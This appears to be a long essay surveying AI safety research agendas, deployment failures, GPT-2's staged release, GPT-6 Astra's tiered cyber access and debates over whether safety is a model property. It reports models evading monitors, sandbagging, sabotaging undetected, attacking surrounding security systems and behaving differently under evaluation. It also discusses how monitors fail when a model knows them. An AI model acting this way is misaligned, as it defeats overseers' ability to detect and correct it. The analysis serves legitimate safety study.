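The 2016 agenda therefore leans towards the narrow definition but doesn't quite match it. It excludes problems more because of what causes the harm than because of when the harm happens. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, but listed these as related problems. The classifier that Anthropic added around Claude Fable 5 to block requests for help with hacking would count as work on abuse, not accidents. Their fuller definition of accidents also mentions implementation errors in machine learning, but none of the five problems is specifically about them.

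### Monitoring becomes a research area

In 2018, Ortega and Maini sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains that assurance covers understanding an AI system and keeping control of it, including whether people can easily and safely turn it off. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, defined the field as machine learning (ML) research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The 2021 paper extended the field beyond harm that starts with a designer's mistake to include attacks and misuse.

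| Area | Aim | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems that withstand attacks and unusual events | Knowing when to ignore a stop sign, such as one a traffic officer is holding upside down |
| Monitoring | Detection of misuse, errors and unexpected abilities | Warning operators of danger without so many false alarms that they stop paying attention |
| Alignment | Systems that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | Serving people's wellbeing when clicks are easier to measure |
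| Systemic safety | Use of machine learning to reduce hazards around AI systems | Finding and repairing security flaws in the surrounding software |

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the division with a wet floor. Robustness is like being a young adult, who is less likely than an elderly person to be badly hurt on it. Monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people away, and systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, like teaching the cleaning robot not to leave puddles.

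The 2016 paper listed trip wires among its suggested remedies for reward hacking. By 2021, building a reliable detector had become a research problem in its own right. Detectors for large images, for example, still could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted models to express their uncertainty accurately, so that when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A person watching the system could then judge when to override it. Monitoring, with three problems, was the only area where they gave every problem the top rating for importance, though they called the ratings a rough sketch.

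Some of the knowledge needed to monitor a system may become available only after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an image system whose users eventually found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. This ability was harmless, but users could find a dangerous one the same way. That is a reason to continue research after deployment, regardless of how much was done before.

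*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 agenda as the wider of the two because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. The 2021 agenda still covers only part of the broad definition. Its work on systemic safety is limited to machine learning research, such as models that detect intruders or help political leaders with forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment but left it out of their agenda, and they did not list access rules, staged release or incident response as research problems. They wrote much more about new tools for the people who run AI systems than about how to run those systems well.

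They also continued to stress early design, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety occur early in development. The report dates from 1984 and concerns buying aircraft, so the figure may not apply to software that a company can update every week. Even if it does, it supports starting early, not keeping research separate from building, since the people building a system make those early decisions.

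### Four real deployments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five 2016 problems against real deployments, looking for cases that fitted the definitions. They had presented the work at a 2020 workshop in Addis Ababa, according to the reference list of *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), so it predates the 2021 agenda.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their examples for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. According to them, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did so, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from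 the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but was not prepared to act, and the investigators named overreliance on automation among the key causes. Both companies had a safety mechanism that worked technically, but people did not use it. The 2016 framing covers designing such a mechanism but not making sure people use it.

The Tesla crash is an odd example of exploration, though, because the car did not steer towards the truck to learn something. Raji and Dobbe include it because Tesla was collecting data from customers' cars and so was in effect testing its product on public roads. The failure to see the truck fits distributional shift better. Under that heading, Amodei and colleagues warned that a safety check may fail silently if it relies on a trained vision system to tell whether a route is clear. Their categories cover the car's failure fairly well, but they do not cover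 the driver's failure.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats side effects as harms that a well-meaning designer failed to foresee. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes knowingly accept harm to others because they profit. They add harms from producing AI systems, such as poor pay for the workers who label training data and the energy that training consumes. But the 2016 paper had set privacy and economic effects aside from the start, so the objection is to where it drew the boundary of safety, and better research on side effects would not answer it.

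Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson as their case of scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version that would advise on treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. This resembles the 2016 problem of learning from an imperfect substitute, except that the obstacle was the law and not the effort of checking. Raji and Dobbe also describe a 2018 cancer drug that changed the guidelines for lung cancer, although its trial results included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's predictions. That can't explain why the Houston project failed, because the centre had ended its work with Watson by 2017. They more usefully suggest choosing tasks that suit machine learning, such as finding patterns in genetic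 data. Amodei and colleagues did not treat the choice of task as a safety problem.

Raji and Dobbe draw three recommendations from these cases. Safety researchers should study errors in engineering practice, including integration and maintenance. They should check their theoretical problems against real cases. They should also take account of everyone a system affects and give those people a meaningful way to object. The first recommendation would bring much of deployment engineering into the field. The third goes beyond even the broad definition, because deciding who gets a say is more political than technical.

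Raji and Dobbe conclude that official accounts of many of these cases hardly ever give a technological malfunction as the cause. They chose the four deployments because they fitted the categories, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that a system can have the right safety feature and still kill someone. The wider argument that safety is not a property of a model starts from failures like these.

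### The case for studying a problem in isolation

The best defence of the 2016 framing is that researchers can run experiments on a problem once they have separated it from its context. Nobody can repeat the Tempe crash with a better warning system, and then with a more attentive operator, to see which change would have saved the pedestrian. In a simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the test thousands of times.

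Amodei and colleagues proposed such a test for side effects. An agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, and researchers check whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to. Others soon built a similar test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simulated environments. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), one of its tasks requires an agent to reach its destination without putting its surroundings in an irreversible state.

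A solution may also transfer from one task to another. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a penalty learned in one job could help in the other. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about reward hacking. If bad rewards have general causes, such as a robot's incomplete view of the room, and are not just individual designers' mistakes, research on those causes can help many designers at once.

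Simplified problems can also mislead researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most research on attacks against image recognition allows the attacker to make only tiny changes to a picture. A malware writer has no such limit and only needs to get past the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems drive progress but advise against focusing too heavily on any one of them. Amodei and colleagues also caution that good methods against side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail.

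But isolation also works for many deployment problems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest deliberately hiding a fault in a model to see whether a detector finds it, which is as clean an experiment as the room full of vases. Raji and Dobbe point out that even overreliance on automation is well studied, though the experiments need human subjects. The defence therefore justifies doing some safety research away from real products, but it doesn't justify leaving monitoring out of the field. The defence is weakest for failures like Uber's, where managers neglected a check they already had, because that neglect depended on the company itself.

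### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 list is still a common reference point. *AI Safety for Everyone*, the 2025 literature review, cites both the original paper and Raji and Dobbe's revision. But recent agendas organise research differently. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, which came from a meeting in May 2026, separates development from control after deployment. Most of the remedies for the cleaning robot would count as development, while trip wires and human approval of risky actions would come closer to control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is about managing risk, which is very different work from choosing a reward function.

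The dispute over context has also continued. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report* from the standpoint of system safety. It appeared five years after he and Raji first presented their criticism of the 2016 list.

The categories in an agenda are only weak evidence of how researchers spend their time. Researchers could be spending more time on reward hacking than they did in 2016 even if no agenda used it as a heading.

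## The staged release of GPT-2: release practice as a subject of research

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full version because people might misuse it. Over the next nine months it published four versions, from the smallest to the largest, while its staff and outside researchers studied what people could do with them. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated misuse as a related problem outside its scope. Its first author, Dario Amodei, also signed the GPT-2 announcement, in which misuse was the main reason for withholding the full model.

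### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 produced reasonable passages about half the time on familiar topics, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data, the training code and the parameters of the largest version.

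OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable for further releases but promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

OpenAI announced its plan to release the models in steps in May, when it released the second version, which had 355 million parameters. It judged this version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, what uses it had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It shared the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security.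 For everyone else, it released sample texts from all four models, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that they could work on detecting machine-written text.

In August, OpenAI released the third version, with 774 million parameters. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third version, could change the plan. Neither did, and it released the full model on 5 November. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding the full model longer would have protected little. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give developers of future models a complete test case of staged release.

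### What researchers learned between the releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed articles generated by GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, to imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's output, and readers would probably find unselected text less credible.

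The Cornell researchers later compared three of the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. That makes sense if the 774-million version is already public, because the decision then affects only the additional harm. But the same reasoning would justify any series of releases with small enough steps, however much more persuasive the last model was than the first. In August, OpenAI had said that the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

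OpenAI trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts. This fell short of OpenAI's August estimate that a detector in real use would probably have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

An invented example shows why 95% is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags only 990 human posts, or about one in eleven of those flagged.

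Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on selected texts) to write extremist propaganda supporting white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This worked, and detectors had low accuracy on the results, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The work showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in practice. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases.

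The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about the full model. OpenAI could observe public use of only the smaller versions, and it thought text generators with more coherent output were more likely to attract misuse. People who used GPT-2 for spam also had no reason to report it. The company acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

### Which parts were research

The credibility tests, the propaganda experiments and the detector easily meet the Frascati criteria. Nobody knew the results beforehand, and others could use them. For instance, OpenAI's engineers found that larger models' texts were harder to recognise as machine-written, but that training a detector on those texts made it more accurate and robust. Anyone building a detector for a different language model could apply this finding.

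Deciding when to publish each version was a release decision that drew on research, rather than research itself. OpenAI weighed the evidence against demand, the chance that others would publish first, and its wish to set an example. It had not announced beforehand what credibility score or detection rate would stop a release, so the findings alone did not settle the decision.

OpenAI was also generous in describing the whole process as an experiment. Learning whether the delay prevented harm would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Little misuse was visible, but that could be because the delay worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The first explanation is harder to defend because several groups replicated the model, so determined people did not have to wait for OpenAI.

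Much of the research didn't depend on public releases. The partners had the full model before it was public, and a good deal of the work on detection needed only the sample texts. Only the study of how people used the smaller models required releasing them, and it produced the least evidence. Staged release still gave researchers time, and it probably encouraged them to work quickly.

The narrow definition of safety research would exclude the detector as work on GPT-2, since OpenAI had already built the model and released parts of it. But the lessons about training detectors came before GPT-2's successors existed, so the same work could count as advance research on those later systems. Whether work fits the narrow definition therefore depends on which system one has in mind. The broad definition includes the technical studies in either case, but it does not count choosing a release date as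 research.

### The objections of 2019

Withholding a model attracts attention to it, and GPT-2 attracted a lot. OpenAI's announcement never called the model too dangerous to release, but the label stuck. When the full version came out, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still called it "spooky". The announcement's discussion of release strategy also ended with a note that the company was hiring, which would not have reassured anyone who suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI's best defence against that suspicion is that it openly admitted doubt about the decision.

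Withholding the weights, data and training code also kept outsiders from properly checking OpenAI's results or looking for faults in the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published by the research group fast.ai the day after the announcement, argued for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention. Its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model, but agreed that judging malicious use takes people from several disciplines and knowledge of how related fields have handled such questions.

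OpenAI had anticipated this conflict in its charter a year earlier. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The 2019 partnerships put some of this into practice and brought in specialists on terrorism and disinformation whom an AI company would not normally employ. But the partnerships gave access to the model only to groups that OpenAI accepted.

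Other critics doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. People had been able to fake pictures with Photoshop for years, and these critics saw no reason why fake text would be worse. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued in reply that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This is a fair answer to the Photoshop comparison, but it describes a possible harm, and nine months of observation turned up no clear case of it. As far as anyone could see in November 2019, the critics were right about GPT-2. Whether they were right about staged release depends on how well it works for models that can do more damage.

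Stability AI also staged its 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which treats staged release as one of several general methods, uses the leak to argue for stronger protection between stages. It also notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The roughly three months between GPT-2's releases were long enough to survey readers, but probably not to study how machine-written text changes public debate.

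### From model sizes to classes of user

By 2026, OpenAI was staging access mainly by user and function, and the main reason was its models' hacking skill. Their success rate in capture-the-flag contests, a standard hacking exercise, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. At the time, the company was preparing a programme to give suitable users more access than the public.

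In August 2026, OpenAI divided that programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that approved defenders in the Blue tier use general models for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Those in the Red tier can also use models trained to find security flaws and write programs that exploit them. OpenAI checks users' identities, restricts what they may do and monitors them.

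The tiers differed greatly in what they let a user do. On an internal set of requests such as bypassing a login, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, so the defenders' tier gave hardly more access than the public had for this kind of work.

GPT-6 Astra arrived a few weeks later. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI had slowed the model's development in August because it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

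The evidence came from tests before the launch. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-run test, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page.

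OpenAI limited the cyber functions because of these results. It released the rest because, after testing its safeguards, it judged that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

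The main jailbreak tests were well designed. In the system card's fixed tests, half the attack prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not succeed on those prompts simply by having trained on that program's attacks. In other tests, an attacker could respond to Astra's answers and try again, and a single unsafe answer counted as a failure. But both kinds tested the model without the surrounding classifiers, so they don't measure how often an attacker would get past the model and classifiers together.

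Axios reported that the first organisations to receive Astra, on 3 September, belonged to Daybreak. OpenAI initially reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to open them to Daybreak Blue later. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the ordinary version for paying customers could help with defensive work such as secure code review but would not create exploits.

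One limit looks more like pricing than safety. Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan got no access, as Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported, although the ordinary version already blocked exploit writing for everyone. OpenAI also sees cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it decides whom to trust with dangerous functions while trying to sell those people a product.

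Subscribers complained about having to wait, and within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy rollout". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* quotes him as saying the company was trying to get Astra to everyone as quickly as it could. The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, by contrast, was meant to leave time between steps.

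The closest equivalent in 2026 took place inside OpenAI. Its staff used Astra under restrictions before it became more widely available within the company, and OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Deployment here informed new engineering, and possibly research, but outsiders can learn only what the company chooses to publish about it.

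### After the launch

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes some results unfavorable to the model. It reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These findings are useful to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. They also show a weakness in one of the safeguards the release depended on, though Astra did these things under instruction and broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests.

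OpenAI kept revising the system card. On 22 September, it corrected a set of medical test results because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. A week later, less than four weeks after the first customers received the model, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of ordinary conversations may be a poor guide to this quite different way of using the model.

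OpenAI took its next step in cyber access on 5 November 2026, exactly seven years after releasing the full GPT-2. It gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security work, and planned to include all approved Red customers over the following weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as serious. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The figures came from OpenAI, and outsiders had verified little of this.

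The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that security researchers in the Blue tier felt the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. The 2% completion rate from August makes the complaint plausible, although it comes from an older model and covers only the riskiest kind of request. The complaint is also a new form of the replication problem from 2019. Limiting one company's model protects people only while attackers can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.

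### Who could check the evidence

| | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI staged | Four sizes of model | Groups of users and cyber functions |
| Time between steps | About three months | Days for most paying users; no fixed date for advanced cyber functions |
| Main measurements | Credibility, detection, propaganda after fine-tuning, signs of misuse | Hacking skill, resistance to jailbreaks, unauthorised actions, evasion of monitors |
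| When researchers made them | Largely between public releases | Largely before the public release |
| Who could test the full abilities | Partners at first, then anyone | OpenAI, outside testers working with it and approved users |
| Whether OpenAI could withdraw access | Not once the weights were public | Yes, because users reach the model through a service |

The last two rows show a trade-off between outside verification and control over use. After November 2019, anyone with the skill and equipment could repeat the GPT-2 tests, but OpenAI could no longer control how people used the model. OpenAI kept that control with Astra, so it could watch for misuse and tighten the limits. However, ordinary customers cannot confirm the Critical rating, because their version refuses the tasks on which the rating was based. OpenAI's published exploit results reflect Daybreak Blue access, so anyone running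 the same public benchmark needs approval to make a fair comparison.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed, with GPT-2 in mind, that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report something embarrassing. For Astra, OpenAI arranged the outside testing itself, bringing in Irregular for hacking, Gray Swan for attacks that hide instructions in what the model reads, and SecureBio for biology.

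At least some unwelcome results reached the public this way. SecureBio tested whether a version of Astra without the usual refusals could evade the screening of dangerous DNA orders. Astra scored 0.728, the highest score SecureBio had given on the test so far, but barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. OpenAI published the result in its own system card and decided how much detail to include.

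## Is safety a property of the model or of its deployment?

OpenAI used both refusal training and controls outside the model to protect GPT-6 Astra from misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, March 2024) argues that protection against misuse must come mainly from outside the model. If this is right, the narrow definition of AI safety research leaves out most of the work that protects people from misuse.

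### The argument from context

Their argument starts from the fact that the same text can be harmless or harmful, depending on what someone does with it. A person who wants to misuse a model can leave the incriminating details out of the request. The model receives exactly what an honest user would have sent, so it has to help both or refuse both. Better training can't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

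Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. A phishing email might warn of an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. A real project manager might send the same message. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. They argue that the only way to stop a model from writing such emails is to stop it from writing emails.

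Suppose a model receives 10,000 identical requests for a deadline reminder with a link, and 10 of them come from thieves. Because the requests are identical, no rule based on their text can separate the thieves from the honest people. Refusing every request stops 10 thieves but turns away 9,990 honest people, and refusing half at random roughly halves both numbers. A scanner at the recipient's company can do better because it can check the link against a list of malicious sites. It works equally well on phishing emails that people write themselves.

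This differs from a jailbreak, which developers might be able to fix. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would write the email, because the thief doesn't need to break any of the model's safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend placing defences where attackers use a model's output, such as in email systems and on social media. They also see promise in monitoring by the company that hosts a model. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps an attack that has already happened, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives. In 2024 they had no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published little about it.

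They would keep red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but change its purpose. The testers would look for new kinds of attack that a model makes possible, so that others can prepare for them. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to build the best possible attack with its own product if it cannot prevent that attack.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

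In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with many of these points but rejected the general conclusion. He argued that some interventions make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the context in which people use it. He added that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He asks where an intervention works best, which is easier to answer than whether safety is a property of the model or of its deployment.

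The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, whatever the user intends. They had listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented. They accepted the correction but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes. A refusal can therefore be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context.

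A simple calculation shows when. Let p be the probability that a request comes from someone who will do harm, H the harm that a refusal would prevent in that case, and B the value that an honest user would lose. Refusing does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The argument from context explains why a model often has to use the same p for everyone who sends the same text, but it doesn't determine which side of the inequality is larger. In the email example p is 0.1%, so a refusal is worthwhile only if H, the harm it prevents, is more than 999 times the honest user's loss. H is unlikely to be that large, since a thief can write the email without help. Because H includes only harm that the refusal prevents, it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do.

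### A weapon, and a model with aims of its own

Even if only one request in a million for instructions to make a biological weapon came from a would-be attacker, refusing them all would be worthwhile if it prevented harm more than about a million times as great as an honest user's loss from being refused. A pathogen that could kill thousands of people might meet that condition, provided the model's help made a real difference.

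Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it would. They wrote that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the attacker's questions would also concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

But a developer can reduce a risk without being sure of removing it. A model that refuses only the most specific questions about weapons doesn't hinder most biologists and may still slow an attacker down. If the attacker splits the project into innocent-looking questions, the argument from context applies again, and monitoring the whole account may reveal more than any single request.

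Downstream defences have gaps too. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but SecureBio's test of Astra suggests that a model might help someone evade it. That is a good reason to have safeguards on the model as well, though they work only while the developer controls the weights.

The calculation also changes as models improve. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited work they had done with others that found a low marginal risk from open models in the automated search for software flaws. That conclusion would be hard to defend for an open model with the abilities OpenAI claims for GPT-6 Cyber.

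The argument from context assumes that the attacker knows something the model does not. That assumption fails when the model pursues harmful aims of its own, because the people around it are the ones who lack information. Whether a model has such aims is a fact about the model, although the damage it can do depends on its permissions and on who is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say that the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, including accidents and reward hacking.

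*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, takes the argument further. Its example is an app that receives a photograph and can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Such an app cannot take over anything, however intelligent its model is and whatever the model may be "thinking". This is true, but a coding agent limited to two answers would be useless.

Testing the model before release is not a complete answer either. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so the tests may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. The company's remedy is to simulate a new model's deployment as realistically as possible before release.

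For a model with harmful aims, it makes sense to work on both the model and its deployment. Suppose it attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and the controls miss one attempt in 100. Harm then gets through in one task in 100,000, and halving either rate halves the risk. This supports O'Keefe. However, engineers may have measured the miss rate on clumsy attempts. A model that knows how its monitors work could wait until they are likely to fail, and the true miss rate would then be much higher than one in 100.

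### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have judged products in their context of use for decades, and the car crashes Raji and Dobbe discuss show why. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this tradition downstream safety. It uses "upstream safety" for work on the abilities of a general model and the safeguards its developer can add, largely without reference to a particular use. Upstream work includes testing whether a language model will explain how to make a bomb, while downstream work includes checking whether an autonomous ship can safely follow a voyage plan generated by a version of that model.

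A self-driving car shows how downstream assessment works. Engineers first specify where the car will operate, including the road layout, speed limits and weather. They then identify hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm, and trace each one to possible causes. They do this systematically with the help of standard prompts, such as asking what happens if something is missing when the car needs it or present when it should not be. For example, the car might overlook a stop sign or see one where there is none.

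General research on models can suggest where to look for hazards. Distributional shift, one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, is a general way for a system to fail rather than a specific hazard. McDermid and colleagues consider what it would involve for a car crossing from France into Germany. Engineers would need to know whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size.

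Size matters because it affects how far away the car can recognise a sign. Suppose the car recognises French signs at 100 metres, and German signs are a fifth smaller. It would then recognise German signs at only about 80 metres, which at 90 kilometres an hour leaves 3.2 seconds to react instead of 4. Whether that is dangerous depends on the brakes, the road and the weather, none of which is a property of the vision model.

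Language models are much harder to assess this way because people use them for so many purposes. One of the three advised on an electric car motor project and found that even a motor is hard to assess without a particular car in mind. The car might have a motor for each wheel or one for the rear axle, and analysing every arrangement is more complex than analysing one design. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose AI is beyond the established methods.

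They also note that traditional engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while in some tests jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time. But a successful jailbreak is not necessarily an accident, and how much harm it does depends on the context, which the tests largely leave out.

Another lesson from older engineering is that a backup adds little protection if it fails in the same way and at the same time as the first safeguard. Two AI models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations, so using one to guard the other is riskier than it looks. The calculation above, which multiplied the chance of a harmful attempt by the chance that the controls miss it, would greatly underestimate the risk if the monitor shared the model's blind spots.

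McDermid and colleagues describe upstream safety as both a contributor to downstream safety and a field in its own right. They regard it as an open research problem to turn general failures, such as reward hacking, into hazards that engineers can look for in a particular application. Solving this problem would require new knowledge about systems in use, which doesn't obviously fit the narrow definition.

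### Whether outsiders can tell which system they are studying

Research on a system in use is difficult if nobody outside the company knows which version is running. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that answers users' requests. It reviews the public documentation of 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them.

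They call this connection a chain of custody, like the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. The company must label the model version it tested and show customers a label for the version in service. It must also explain which changes in behaviour trigger a new evaluation or limit the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

The researchers also ran four limited experiments on deployed systems. One examined answers that redirect a risky request towards something safer without refusing it. Another compared DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, across different endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the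 date.

The researchers could not determine exactly what caused these differences. A difference between languages may well come from the model's training, while a difference between endpoints may come from how each host runs the model. A change over 30 days could reflect a new model, a new filter or a new instruction. An outsider who doesn't know what the provider changed can observe the effect but can't tell which of these caused it.

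Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found much the same in a different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. A silent update is a change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users but that the provider does not disclose. Their results for the developers show where the chain breaks:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
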